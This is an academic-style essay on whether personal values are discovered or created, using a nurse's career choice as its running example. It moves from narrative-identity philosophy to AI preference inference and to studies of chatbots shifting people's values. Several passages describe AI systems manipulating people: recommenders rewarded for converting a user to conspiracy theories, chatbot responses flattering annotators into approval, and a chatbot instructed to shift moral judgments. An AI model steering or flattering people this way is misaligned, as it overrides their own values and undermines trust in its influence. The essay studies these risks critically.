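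If Nadia is almost equally drawn to the course and the ward, telling the finishing story could therefore lead her to enrol. It probably wouldn't make craft much more important to her that afternoon, but a year of acting on the story might, as Beauvoir would expect.

*Living as Storytelling* (2006), a short discussion of Velleman's view, distinguishes acting on one's understanding of one's story from working out afterwards what one was doing. A person who works it out afterwards discovers that past part of her life story rather than creating it. For two years Nadia described her repairs as a way of switching off, so she wasn't acting on the finishing story when she began. She can still be wrong about why she repaired the chairs, even if saying what she will do next year helps to make it true.

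One difficulty is that almost any action can continue almost any story. Nadia could take the course to teach woodwork to patients, which would suit the caring story. Velleman can answer that the narrator looks for the action that the person's actual motives would best explain, not just for a satisfying plot. This makes the theory less arbitrary, but the choice then depends mostly on motives Nadia already has. He has also come to think that narrative provides a kind of understanding distinct from causal explanation, and says that this complicates his view.

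Velleman supports the theory with psychological experiments. In one, far more people predicted that they would vote than usually do, and those who predicted it voted at a higher rate than average. He takes this to show that some people voted because they had said they would. But people who expect to vote usually have other reasons to vote, so that comparison alone doesn't show that the prediction caused them to vote. In another experiment, shy people who were led to blame their anxiety on something else behaved less shyly. Most of these experiments are several decades old, so they need recent replications.

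Self-fulfilling stories can also trap people. In a posthumous 1945 book, the psychologist Prescott Lecky suggested that some bright pupils never learn to spell because they believe they are poor spellers and act consistently with that belief. Velleman thinks Lecky overstated this, but hopes that a motive for consistency is at least one of the causes. If it is, a pupil who correctly believes every year that he spells badly could still be wrong to think he has discovered a limit to his ability.

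### People who don't live their lives as a story

Defenders of narrative often combine two claims, that people naturally experience their lives as stories and that they need to do so to live well. Strawson separates the claims and rejects both.

Strawson calls people Diachronic if they feel that the self they are now was there in the distant past and will be there in the distant future. Episodic people lack this feeling, although they know they are the same human beings as before. Strawson counts himself as Episodic. He remembers falling out of a boat and seeing the water rush up towards him, but he doesn't feel that this happened to the self he is now. He has no sense of his life as a narrative and no interest in what he has made of it. He cares about how he is now, which his past has shaped much as practice improves a musician's playing even if she never thinks about the practice sessions.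 Strawson also mentions Michel de Montaigne, who complained of a terrible memory and was famous for his friendship with Étienne de la Boétie.

If Nadia were Episodic, she might mind a badly glued joint as much as anyone, yet have no story about how she came to care. If such people exist, a person can have a value without having a story about it.

Lukić (2024) replies that the exceptions are very few, and that Strawson's argument limits the narrative view without providing a valid alternative. Hyvärinen, in *‘Against Narrativity’ Reconsidered*, agrees with Strawson that many claims about narrative are overstated, and easily recognises himself in the description of an Episodic person. Strawson's evidence comes mainly from introspection, his friends and writers he has read, so it can't show how common such people are. But a single person who lives well without a story is enough to refute the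 claim that everyone needs one, so Lukić's reply is better suited to defending a claim about most people.

A follower of MacIntyre could say that a life can have the unity of a story even if the person living it doesn't feel that unity. Strawson answers that this would be trivial, because any life, even a dog's, can be the subject of a good biography. Velleman's theory avoids this dispute because it doesn't require a single life story. He thinks people tell themselves many small, unconnected stories, such as ones about eating a meal or answering the phone. Strawson would call it trivial to describe making coffee as a narrative, but Velleman's theory isn't trivial, because it implies that people are more likely to do something if they have told themselves they are doing it.

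Strawson also argues that the more people narrate their lives, the less accurately they are likely to understand themselves. He cites research suggesting that every conscious recall of an event alters the memory of it. Yet he accepts that storytelling needn't falsify anything, since good journalists select facts and connect them without inventing any. An altered memory may still be accurate about what matters most. John Dean testified at the Watergate hearings about his conversations with President Nixon, and tapes later showed that he was largely right about people's basic positions but wrong about their exact words.

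Nadia could similarly misremember the date of the clinic's offer and still be right about why she refused it. But a story can mislead without containing anything false. If she tells the finishing story and leaves out the shifts she covered, a listener will get the wrong idea of why she left her classes.

### What psychologists have learned from life stories

The psychologist Dan McAdams divides personality into three levels. Traits such as anxiousness are the most basic, values and goals are intermediate, and life stories form the third level. A person's story connects her traits and values to the events of her life. Psychologists use the term "narrative identity" for the story a person develops about herself that gives her life unity and purpose.

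In McAdams's life-story interview, a person divides her life into chapters. She then describes important scenes, including a high point, a low point and a turning point, and explains what they mean to her. The interviewer also asks about her hopes for the future, her beliefs and values, and any theme that runs through her life.

Trained coders then read the transcript. They rate agency by how far the teller presents herself as able to influence her own life, and communion by how far she describes closeness to other people. They also look for redemption, in which a bad experience leads to something good, and contamination, in which a good one turns bad. Nadia's story would be redemptive if she said that a patient's death had devastated her but that repairing chairs afterwards had shown her how she wanted to live. Two coders can rate the same passages separately to check whether they agree.

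A redemptive story is weak evidence that hardship revealed a value. According to *Self-Defining Memories and Well-Being in European American and Chinese Emerging Adults*, people draw on plots prominent in their culture, and European Americans often tell redemptive stories. Nadia might therefore describe her patient's death as a turning point partly because she has heard many stories with turning points.

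If stories help to make people who they are, changes in the story should sometimes come before changes in the person. The psychologist Jonathan Adler tested this in *Living into the story* (2012). Forty-seven adults wrote nearly 600 narratives about themselves, before starting psychotherapy and after every session, over 12 assessment points, and completed a measure of mental health each time. On average, agency in the narratives increased but coherence did not. Increases in agency were associated with improvements in mental health and came before them.

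This order fits Velleman's theory, but it doesn't prove that the new stories caused the improvement. All the participants were in therapy, which could have changed their stories quickly and their symptoms more slowly. Someone who is starting to recover might also write more confidently before a questionnaire picks up any difference. *The development of narrative identity in the psychodynamic treatment of avoidant personality disorder* adds that Adler's participants were evaluating recent therapy sessions, whereas most research on coherence uses stories about the more distant past. So the lack of a rise in coherence is only weak evidence against philosophers who think people need a unified life story.

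*Narrative Identity, Traits, and Trajectories of Depression and Well-Being* covers more people and a longer period. Every year for nine years, 157 adults, aged 56 on average, wrote about their greatest challenge, producing 1,211 accounts. Agency and communion in these accounts were associated with well-being and depression, even after the researchers controlled for personality traits. But these associations don't establish which changed first, so the study doesn't replicate Adler's main finding, which needs testing in a much larger group.

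A negative life story may sometimes be accurate. *Life stories of patients with personality disorders before and after treatment* compares 30 adults with borderline personality disorder and 30 without it. Those with the disorder told more negative stories, with fewer themes of fulfilled agency and communion. They may have had less control over their lives and fewer secure relationships. If so, changing their stories without changing their lives would make the stories less true.

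### Whether stories reveal or change values

Most of this research concerns mental health, and few studies seem to link life stories to personal values. Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2022), in *Opportunities and Challenges of Extracting Values in Autobiographical Narratives*, asked 106 students in New Zealand to write about a positive experience and a great challenge. Another 152 described seven memories central to their life stories. The researchers used a list of 1,068 words to count those associated with each of Schwartz's ten values, and compared the counts with the students' answers to a values questionnaire.

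The average correlation between the values in the stories and the questionnaire scores was only 0.07 in the first group and 0.12 in the second. Even in the second group, the stories accounted for little more than 1% of the variation in the scores. Benevolence came first on both measures, but achievement was among the top three values only in the stories. Fischer and his colleagues suggest that this is because memorable episodes often involve proving oneself.

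The low correlations may be due more to the method than to any real difference between the values students express in their stories and the ones they report. Counting words can't distinguish "success meant everything to me" from "I stopped caring about success". In the first group, the word counts for a value often correlated at least as strongly with questionnaire scores for some other value as with scores for the same value.

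The study also can't show whether telling a story changes what someone values. To test that, researchers could randomly assign people to tell the same events in one of two ways, then measure their values and conduct months later. The choice blindness experiments give some reason to expect an effect, since people who argued for an answer they had never given moved towards it. But a political opinion is much easier to change than a commitment built up over years.

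Nadia can at least check her two stories against facts that neither was invented to explain. If she has a shed full of repaired chairs that she has never offered to anyone, the caring story is probably wrong about her hobby. If messages from the time show that she loved the evening classes and left only to cover shifts, the finishing story is wrong about them. If such facts rule out neither story, she may become committed to whichever she tells more often, and that could depend on who asks. The college will want to hear about finishing things and her ward manager about caring, so if the college interviews her first, she will have practised the finishing story before anyone asks for the other.

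## What each view implies for an AI inferring a person's values

Suppose Nadia consults an AI assistant before she speaks to the college or her manager. The assistant can read two years of her messages and calendar entries and ask her questions. To advise her well, it has to estimate how much she cares about craft compared with nursing. But if her answers partly depend on who asks, it isn't obvious what the assistant should estimate.

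### How an AI infers values from choices

In AI research, a reward function is a rule that gives each outcome a number and stands in for what a person wants. Suppose the assistant scores Nadia's two plans out of ten for how much craft and how much nursing each would give her:

| | Craft | Nursing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the furniture course | 9 | 1 |
| Stay on the ward | 2 | 10 |

If w is the weight she puts on craft, then:

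reward of a plan = w × craft score + (1 − w) × nursing score

At a weight of 0.5, the ward scores 6 and the course scores 5. At 0.8, the course scores 7.4 and the ward scores 3.6. The plans tie at about 0.56.

The assistant can't observe w, so it has to work backwards from Nadia's choices. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the most common model for doing this, called Boltzmann rationality. It allows for people who usually choose the better option but sometimes slip:

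P(choice) ∝ exp(β × reward)

Here β measures how reliably someone picks what she prefers. If β is zero, she picks at random, and as it rises she comes closer to always picking the better option. Suppose β is 1, and the assistant starts out thinking that weights of 0.5 and 0.8 are equally likely. It asks Nadia which plan she would choose, and she says the course. Someone with a weight of 0.5 would give that answer 27% of the time, and someone with a weight of 0.8 would give it 98% of the time. The assistant's confidence in 0.8 should therefore rise from 50% to:

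0.98 / (0.98 + 0.27) ≈ 78%

Inverse reinforcement learning is a way to infer a person's values from their behaviour. Developers train chatbots with a related technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators compare pairs of responses and say which is better. A second model learns to predict their judgments, and the developers train the chatbot to produce responses that this model scores highly.

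Both techniques normally assume that the person has a reward function before anyone asks, and that it doesn't change while the AI learns it. Under these assumptions, Nadia's answer is evidence of a weight she already had. But the question may have raised that weight by making her picture the workshop. The same calculation could then be right about the current weight but wrong about the weight before the question.

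Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values to see what they assumed about those values. They found that 79% of the papers neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 53% treated values as static. The last figure is uncertain, because pairs of readers agreed only 51% of the time on whether a paper treated values as static. The sample also favoured preferences, because Smart and colleagues drew it from papers that cite four influential works, three of which are about learning from human preferences or feedback. All the papers date from 2016 to 2024, so the figures don't describe more recent research.

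### Four accounts of what the assistant is looking for

The standard assumption suits some views of personal values better than others:

| View | What the assistant aims at | What counts as evidence | What an error would be | What asking does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | the value Nadia already has | earlier conduct, feelings and answers, corrected for bias | an estimate that differs from the value she had before the conversation | measures, unless it disturbs what it measures |
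| Constructivism | what follows from all her attitudes | her attitudes, and facts she may not know | missing an attitude, a fact or something that follows from them | measures if it reveals what follows, and intervenes if it adds an attitude |
| Self-interpretation | a description that fits her and helps to shape her | her history, and her response to rival descriptions | a description that her history rules out | measures and intervenes at once |
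| Radical choice | the choice she makes | the choice and what she does about it | presenting a prediction as a value she already has | prompts her to choose |

If the detection view is right, the assistant should give most weight to evidence from before it spoke to Nadia, such as old messages to her sister. A realist like Kirwin would add that even a perfect estimate of how much Nadia values craft wouldn't show how much craft is worth. She might value it little only because she hasn't yet learned to see what is good about it.

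A constructivist assistant would do more than record preferences. If it found the bursary, for example, it should work out what Nadia would want if she knew about it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss proposals of this kind, in which an AI serves the preferences a person would have if she were better informed or had thought harder. These proposals are open to Carlsmith's worry that different ways of improving Nadia's information or thinking might lead to different answers.

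Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also propose modelling how people arrive at preferences. In their model, a person evaluates her options by several separate standards, then weighs those standards against each other where she can before deciding. The assistant could use this model to record that Nadia ranks the ward first out of loyalty to her colleagues. A single weight on "nursing" would not distinguish that loyalty from a wish for a secure salary, and the two reasons would lead to different advice if her colleagues left.

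On Taylor's view, the assistant has already interpreted Nadia by offering her only two headings, "craft" and "nursing". She may instead care about finishing things, which the course would let her do, but so might a different kind of nursing. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) makes a related criticism, that preferences indiscriminately mix a person's values with other signals. It recommends "thick" models of value, which also represent how people justify their values and what those values mean socially. These models would give the assistant better descriptions to offer Nadia, but if Taylor is right, each description could still change what she feels.

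If nothing settles Nadia's choice between craft and nursing, there is no weight for the assistant to find. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that people sometimes have "preferential gaps", where they neither prefer one option nor like both equally. A single number can't represent a gap, but a range can. If Nadia's past supports any weight between 0.4 and 0.7, and the ward is the better choice at one end of that range and the course at the other, the assistant should leave the choice to her. But an assistant could also report that range because it hadn't yet learned enough. More questions would help in that case, but if the gap is real, they might only push her to one side of it.

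### Why behaviour fits many sets of values

Detection views give the assistant a definite target, but it may be impossible to identify that target from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed why. They describe a person by a reward function and a "planner", which is whatever turns her wants into actions, including all her biases:

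planner(reward function) = behaviour

An observer sees only the behaviour. Suppose that Nadia repairs chairs every free Saturday instead of taking an extra shift. At least three accounts fit this perfectly:

| Reward for repairing chairs | Reward for the extra shift | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | does whatever has the highest reward |
| −1 | 0 | does whatever has the lowest reward |
| 0 | 0 | repairs chairs whatever the rewards are |

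More observation can't rule out the second account, on which Nadia hates repairing chairs and always does what she likes least, though nobody would believe it. Even if the assistant knew what she would do in every possible situation, it could reverse both the planner and all her rewards without changing any prediction.

When theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a theory. By that measure, reversing both the rewards and the planner adds almost no complexity. The third account may even be simpler than the truth, because a realistic account would have to specify how strongly each of Nadia's biases affects her. They argue for this without proving it, and their formal results assume a reasonable choice of programming language. They conclude that an AI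 needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as behaving sensibly, and that it can't get these from observation alone.

A designer could exclude the absurd accounts, but a sensible observer could still believe more than one of those left. Nadia might repair chairs because she loves craft, or she might care more about her patients and give in each Saturday to whatever is more pleasant. Asking her would only partly solve the problem, because her answers are also behaviour, and to interpret them the assistant needs to assume something about how honest and self-aware she is.

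Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think resource rationality may help. This principle holds that many apparent biases are sensible uses of limited time and attention. Someone who always does what she likes least isn't saving any effort, so the principle counts against the reversed account. It also gives more weight to decisions people thought about for longer. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered related ideas and thought them extremely difficult to apply in practice. Resource rationality is itself an assumption about what sensible behaviour looks like, so it supports their conclusion that an AI needs such an assumption.

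Friends face the same problem when they say what Nadia "really" wants, and they often agree, presumably because they share assumptions. Someone who thinks values are discovered can accept this and say that some facts are hard to establish. But if two reasonable sets of assumptions give different answers and nothing about Nadia favours either, it is less plausible that there was one right answer to discover.

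### An accurate estimate of a moving value

Suppose the assistant always knows Nadia's weight on craft exactly. The weight is 0.5 at the start of the conversation. The assistant asks when she last lost track of time, what she is proudest of having made, and what she would regret never having tried. Each question raises her weight by 0.1, so the assistant's estimate goes from 0.5 to 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and it is correct at every step.

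Nobody has lied to Nadia, and no measure of accuracy would reveal a problem. Yet the assistant would have advised her to stay on the ward before the conversation, and now it would advise her to leave. It could try to serve the values she had at the start, those she has now, or those she will endorse later. To compare these, suppose that a year on the course would keep her weight at 0.8, and a year on the ward would bring it down to 0.4:

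| Values the assistant serves | Weight on craft | Course | Ward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 0.5 | 5.0 | 6.0 | stay |
| Current | 0.8 | 7.4 | 3.6 | enrol |
| Later, if she enrols | 0.8 | 7.4 | 3.6 | glad she enrolled |
| Later, if she stays | 0.4 | 4.2 | 6.8 | glad she stayed |

If the assistant serves her initial values, it protects her from its own influence, but it also ignores anything she learned by answering. If the question about losing track of time reminded her of something important, she could reasonably complain that the assistant was still acting on the values she had before she remembered it.

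Serving her current values respects what she thinks now, but it gives the assistant great influence through its choice of questions. If the assistant had asked about patients who thanked her, her weight might have fallen to 0.2, and it would then have recommended the ward just as accurately.

Nadia would endorse either plan once she had lived with it, so her later endorsement doesn't decide between them. The assistant could break the tie by comparing how satisfied she would be, which is 7.4 with the course and 6.8 with the ward. This assumes that the scores of two different future Nadias are comparable. It also gives the assistant a reason to change her values. At a weight of 0.2, the ward would score 8.4, so if that weight would last, an assistant aiming to make her as satisfied as possible should have asked about her patients.

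The four views disagree about what would justify the move to 0.8. A constructivist would ask whether it follows from Nadia's earlier attitudes together with facts she had overlooked, and Taylor would ask whether the new emphasis makes better sense of her past. A defender of detection might suspect that her weight was 0.8 all along and that the first estimate was wrong. The conversation alone would not refute this, since her answers would be much the same either way.

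### Reward functions that an AI can influence

Several researchers had already studied how an AI can gain by changing what people want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built on that work with a general model of preferences that change. In the standard model of an AI making decisions, its actions change the state of the world, and a fixed reward function scores the results. Carroll and colleagues add a variable, θ, for the person's cognitive state, meaning anything that affects how she evaluates what happens. Each θ has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can change it:

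(world, θ) + action → (new world, new θ)

In Nadia's case, θ is how much weight she gives to craft. Designers have to decide which θ to use to evaluate the AI's actions, because the model doesn't determine this. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding, mostly by finding small cases in which each goes wrong.

One option is for the AI to add up the ratings a person gives each moment as they live through it. Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but he would want more if he came to believe them. He would rate the first one the AI shows him at −100 and each later one at +100. The total is positive from the third onwards, so this objective rewards the AI for converting him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time pursue roughly this objective.

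If the AI serves Bob's initial preferences instead, it will leave him alone. But if he already believes the theories when he first uses it, the AI will try to keep him believing them, even if he would otherwise have changed his mind. Serving initial preferences can also make someone miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, although he would hate the life. An AI that served his initial ambition would encourage him to become a poet and then keep him from quitting.

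A third option is to let the person judge everything at the end. This permits any influence that leaves her approving of the result. RLHF is similar in one respect, since annotators judge a chatbot's response after reading it, and the response can flatter or mislead them into approving.

Designers could also pick one reward function as the correct one, such as what the person would want if she were free of biases. Detection views and constructivism would each imply a candidate, but someone has to decide between them. The mathematics can't settle that choice, because the same numbers can describe different stories. Suppose a boy rates his first violin lesson at −100, then learns to love music and rates each later lesson at +100. These numbers are the same as Bob's, but most people would call the boy's case education.

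Under the most cautious proposal, the AI may act only if every version of the person who could result would consider its behaviour at least as good as doing nothing. If Nadia would stay on the ward without the assistant, steering her onto the course fails this test, because at a weight of 0.5 she ranks the course lower. An evening class might pass. If it scored 5 for craft and let her keep 9 for nursing, it would beat the ward by 7 to 6 at a weight of 0.5, and by 5.8 to 3.6 at 0.8. Nadia has already dropped out of two evening classes, so these scores may be generous. If there is no such compromise, the AI can only do nothing. Carroll and colleagues conclude that every objective they examined either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical, so there may be no straightforward solution.

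### Preferences formed while answering

In Carroll's model, there is some reward function at each moment. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, question whether annotators have a preference to report at all. They argue that some responses are "non-attitudes", which people produce only because someone asked. Some preferences form on the spot, as preference reversals suggest, and some answers reflect a badly designed question. They think genuine preferences tend to stay the same over time and across wordings, predict what people do, and fit their related attitudes.

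Removing the least consistent annotators from two sets of annotations reversed the majority's verdict about whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and moved average ratings by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. Such verdicts can therefore depend heavily on whose answers developers include. The reversed verdicts weren't necessarily wrong, though, because removing any large group of annotators would probably reverse some close votes.

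Consistency is also an imperfect sign of a genuine preference. Ghafouri and colleagues note that an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" can be perfectly consistent while answering a different question from the one the researchers meant. Conversely, Nadia would look inconsistent if she answered the same question before and after her conversation with the assistant, but she might have changed her mind for good reasons.

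Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, conclude from research of this kind that eliciting preferences is itself an intervention. They divide preferences into four layers (immediate wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values), all of which can change through interaction. An AI should therefore try to improve a person's well-being within limits on how it may change her. For example, it should not create conflict between her layers of preference or make her factual beliefs less accurate.

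Another limit concerns how far the AI moves her preferences from where they would otherwise have been. They add up the gap at each step:

total influence = sum of the gaps between her preferences with the AI and without it

If Nadia's weight would have stayed at 0.5 without the assistant, its three questions produce gaps of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, for a total of 0.6. If she would have reached 0.8 at the same pace by thinking on her own, the total is zero. So the same conversation may count as a large influence or none, depending on how her weight would have changed without the assistant, which nobody can observe. Kanwal and Tran accept that the right comparison varies. A teaching system might be compared with a human tutor. If the person were heading towards addiction, comparing the AI with no intervention would be a mistake.

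They also require that the person not reject what happened at the end. Nadia would pass this test whichever plan she followed, so the test alone excludes little. Most exclusions have to come from the limit on influence, but they don't specify how large that limit should be or how to measure preferences. They present their limits as one possible set, not the only correct one.

### The case for relying on preferences

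Even the critics think preferences are good enough for many purposes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention buying groceries, planning a trip and solving maths homework, where people usually know how to trade quality against cost or time against comfort. A single reward function can summarise these trade-offs. Ghafouri and colleagues say the standard model works reasonably well when one response is clearly better than another. They also defend learning from some unstable preferences, because a person who picks A over B in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference worth knowing. Kanwal and Tran think simple models may be adequate for systems whose influence is small and brief.

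Even in harder cases, one argument for relying on the preferences Nadia shows in her choices is that the assistant's designers don't have to decide what counts as a real value or an improvement in her character. Any method that goes beyond her choices gives the designers more room to overrule her, and they might do so in their employer's interest. But an assistant that changes her choices by asking about them can also overrule her, without anyone deciding that it should.

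Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest judging a general-purpose assistant by the standards of its role, which the people it affects should negotiate and agree on. A good careers adviser would ask Nadia about the ward as well as the workshop, tell her about the bursary, and point out that her answers had shifted during the conversation. The adviser could do all this without knowing whether Nadia was discovering or creating her values. A defender of preferences could reply that Nadia also has preferences about advice. She might want the assistant to challenge her, or never to mention the patient who died in March. But the assistant could change those preferences by asking about them.

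## Experiments with AI systems that elicit or discuss values

Researchers have begun to measure whether talking to an AI system changes what people say they value. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 200 adults in the United States wrote advice on three real dilemmas from Reddit. Each dilemma involved a conflict between someone's own aims and their ties to other people. In one, a 23-year-old who paid half his family's rent and did most of the care for a younger sibling had signed a lease two hours away. After each piece of advice, participants answered 19 questions based on Schwartz's circle of values.

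Only the second dilemma involved AI. Before writing their advice on it, 150 participants discussed it for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT (GPT-5.4), Claude (Sonnet 4.6) or Gemini (3 Flash), 50 with each. The researchers used a prompt that named no values and instructed all three models to help people think without recommending anything. The other 50 participants read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations already in the dilemma.

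Participants rated each item from 1 to 6, and the main score compared two kinds of value:

personal focus = average rating of 7 personal items − average rating of 10 social items

The personal items covered openness to change and self-enhancement, and the social items covered conservation and self-transcendence. Personal focus rose by 0.43 points among people who talked to ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini, compared with the people who only read. Rating three of the seven personal items one point higher, with no other changes, would raise a person's score by 0.43. Most of the increase came from self-enhancement, which includes achievement and power. Ratings for self-transcendence fell by at most 0.2 points, so concern for other people declined little.

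Everyone wrote about the third dilemma without AI, and the groups no longer differed detectably, with remaining gaps of −0.06 to 0.08. About a third of this convergence came from the readers, whose personal focus had risen by 0.11 points in the meantime. Personal focus fell by 0.20 to 0.27 points among those who had talked to an AI, but remained slightly higher than at the start. Perhaps giving advice on three such dilemmas makes people's focus more personal anyway, and the conversation only made this happen sooner.

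### Changed values or changed answers

If a value has to be relatively stable, as Tiberius thinks, a shift that disappears within half an hour is not a change of values. Rahman and colleagues similarly think that a person's broad priorities change over years, while the values active during a particular judgment vary with the situation. They compare the conversation to a magnet that briefly deflects a compass.

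The compass comparison suits the detection view because a compass has a true direction to return to. But the experiment doesn't show that each person returned to their own earlier priorities. Participants answered a different 19 questions each time, and the researchers compared group averages, which can return to their earlier levels even if individuals' priorities have changed. One difference appeared only after the third dilemma, when people who had talked to an AI varied less than the readers in how sharply they ranked some values above others. Some effect of the conversation may therefore have lasted, though it is unclear what it was.

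The conversation could also have changed how people understood the questions. Someone who has spent ten minutes thinking about whether a stranger should accept a promotion may think of promotions when she rates how much success matters to her. When she answered the same question half an hour earlier, she might have been thinking of school prizes. Her two ratings could differ, and both be sincere, without any change in her values.

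Even a brief shift could matter if a person makes a decision while it lasts. Nadia might discuss the college with an assistant and send her reply right afterwards. But Rahman and colleagues did not score which side participants' advice favoured, so the experiment can't show whether the shift affected that advice. Participants did reuse words and ideas from their conversations. Their advice resembled what the AI had written to them more than what the same AI had written to someone else about the same dilemma.

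It is also unclear how much the AI contributed to the shift. The people who conversed spent about four minutes longer on the second dilemma than the readers did, and their conversations could raise considerations that the fixed text left out. Spending those four minutes talking with a friend or making notes alone might have had the same effect. The researchers suggest that all three models lean towards the values of Western, educated populations, which would explain why they moved people in the same direction. This remains a hypothesis because the study did not vary the models' leanings.

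The effects of deliberate attempts to change people seem to last longer. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which people chatted for five minutes with a chatbot instructed to shift their moral judgments. Their judgments were still different two weeks later, while neutral chats had no effect. In an older study without AI, a single 30-minute exercise designed to make people care more about others had detectable effects four weeks later. Results like these count against the idea that people's answers always return to a fixed set of values. They don't show that the participants created their own values, since someone else chose the direction of the change.

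### Values extracted from a month of conversation

An AI system might also influence a person's values by telling her what they are. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) asked 20 people to chat for about a month with Day, a chatbot that ran on Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers instructed Day to behave like a curious friend and did not mention values. Each participant sent Day an average of 159 messages, on topics such as jobs, families and dinners. Participants also completed a 57-item questionnaire based on Schwartz's theory. An AI model then used each person's chats to answer the same questionnaire on their behalf, and explained every answer in the first person. Participants examined the results in a long interview.

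The AI's answer matched the participant's own 30% of the time and came within one point of it, on a six-point scale, 64% of the time, but two sets of random answers would come that close 44% of the time. When participants compared a chart of the AI's answers with a chart of their own, without knowing which was which, 5 of the 20 thought the AI's chart represented them better.

Participants also rated answers that an AI had written in their voice, to questions such as what the wealthy owe society. On a scale from 0 to 100 for being "like me", answers based on a person's chats scored 77 and answers meant to express the opposite of that person's outlook scored 35, so participants did not accept just any description of themselves. But answers based on randomly chosen values scored 51, partly because they were agreeable and vague.

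Some participants changed their view of themselves after reading the explanations. One doctoral student had given himself 5 out of 6 for caring that his country is secure and stable. The AI gave him 2, because the subject had never come up in his chats. "Wait, this one is really true," he said. "I just don't think about it." A historian had said she cared about nature, but the AI gave her a low score for it. She decided the score was fair in one respect, since she did little to protect nature. Others concluded they had misread a question.

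Participants also rejected some of the AI's explanations. One woman had told Day that she was embarrassed to exist, and the AI inferred that avoiding shame was extremely important to her. She replied that she didn't really care what other people thought. Another participant laughed when the AI cited his cheap kebab as evidence that he didn't want to be rich.

The doctoral student's remarks in the interview are consistent with at least three interpretations. His questionnaire answer may have been careless, in which case the AI corrected it. He may value his country's stability without talking about it, as the joiner values craft, and a fluent explanation may have led him to abandon a true answer. Yun and colleagues suspect this and call it automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. Or he may have had no settled attitude until he read the explanation and agreed with it.

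The study can't separate discovery from persuasion or from making up one's mind. To do that, the researchers could have given some participants equally fluent explanations for false scores, much as the choice blindness experiments did with political answers, and asked everyone to repeat the questionnaire a month later. If people revised their answers just as readily to match the false scores, the explanations would be persuading them and not revealing anything.

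Yun and colleagues are uneasy about presenting such systems as tools for self-discovery because, they say, this assumes "a stable, discoverable self that AI can excavate", when conversation may help to construct the self it describes. Someone who chats with Day during her exams might receive a profile of an anxious person and then begin to see herself that way. Yun and colleagues recommend that such systems show how a person's values have changed over time, along with the evidence for each inference and the reasons to doubt it.

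The researchers' worry also applies to their own measure of accuracy. They chose Schwartz's questionnaire as a benchmark partly because they consider values relatively stable. If a month of chatting had changed what someone valued, the AI could describe her values accurately as they were one week and still disagree with her answers from another. The participants were 23 on average, an age when values change more than they do later, and many were moving abroad or starting careers. The researchers had recruited them through their own networks.

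### Training people to fit the algorithm

Researchers can also change people's answers on purpose. An algorithm that infers a reward function from people's choices learns the wrong function if it assumes the wrong rule for how they choose. Most researchers respond by looking for a more realistic rule, but Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to get people to follow the rule the algorithm assumes.

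Their participants learned the scoring of a simple driving game and then compared clips of two routes. In one version of the scoring, each move costs 1 point, a coin earns 1 and reaching the destination earns 50. Suppose that the destination is six moves away and each clip lasts three moves. Route A makes a detour for a coin and ends seven moves from the destination. Route B drives straight and ends three moves from it:

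| | Points scored in the clip | Best final score from there | Points lost by poor choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | −2 | 41 | 3 |
| Route B | −3 | 44 | 0 |

Someone who adds up the points in the clip will prefer A, while someone who looks at regret, the researchers' term for how far the driver fell short of the best possible choices, will prefer B.

The researchers tried to move people towards each rule in three ways. Displaying the relevant number beside each clip worked for both rules, with about 40 people in each group. Training people to calculate the number also worked for both, with 10 people per group. Other groups had the same training but then judged clips from a different game. Of these, only the people trained to add up points followed their rule significantly more than untrained people did. Calculating regret may have tired the people trained to do it, and untrained people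 already judged largely by regret.

The third method, tested with 9 people per group, changed only the question. People asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" relied slightly but significantly more on points than people asked which path they preferred. Asking which path reflected "better decision-making" had no significant effect. In a version of the game that involved chance, a question designed to encourage a third rule moved people significantly towards regret instead. The altered answers usually helped the algorithm learn the game's scoring.

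Everyone in a given game had learned the same scoring, so their answers probably didn't differ because they wanted different things. This supports the detection view's reply to the method test, that one way of asking may be better than another.

The experimenters had given the participants their aim, so there was no personal value to discover or create. Nobody has taught Nadia how to score her life, and she may be trying to decide whether to judge the coming year by what happens during it or by where it leaves her. If developers trained her to answer in one of these ways, they might think they were measuring her values more accurately when they were partly deciding them for her.

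### Interviews that put values into words

Some researchers use AI interviews to help people say what they value in the first place. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, proposed an early method called moral graph elicitation, which draws on Taylor's philosophy. A language model interviews people about what matters in a particular situation, such as when someone asks a chatbot for advice about abortion. The values that emerge go onto "values cards", and the method then links pairs of cards like this:

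(situation, card 1, card 2) = card 2 is wiser than card 1 in this situation

Together, these links form the moral graph, which the researchers propose as a target for training AI models. *OpenAI x DFT*, a report on the first run, describes an OpenAI-funded study of 500 people chosen to represent the US population. According to *New paper on aligning AI with human values*, 89.1% of participants felt the process represented them well, and 89% thought the final graph was fair, even if others had not judged their own value the wisest.

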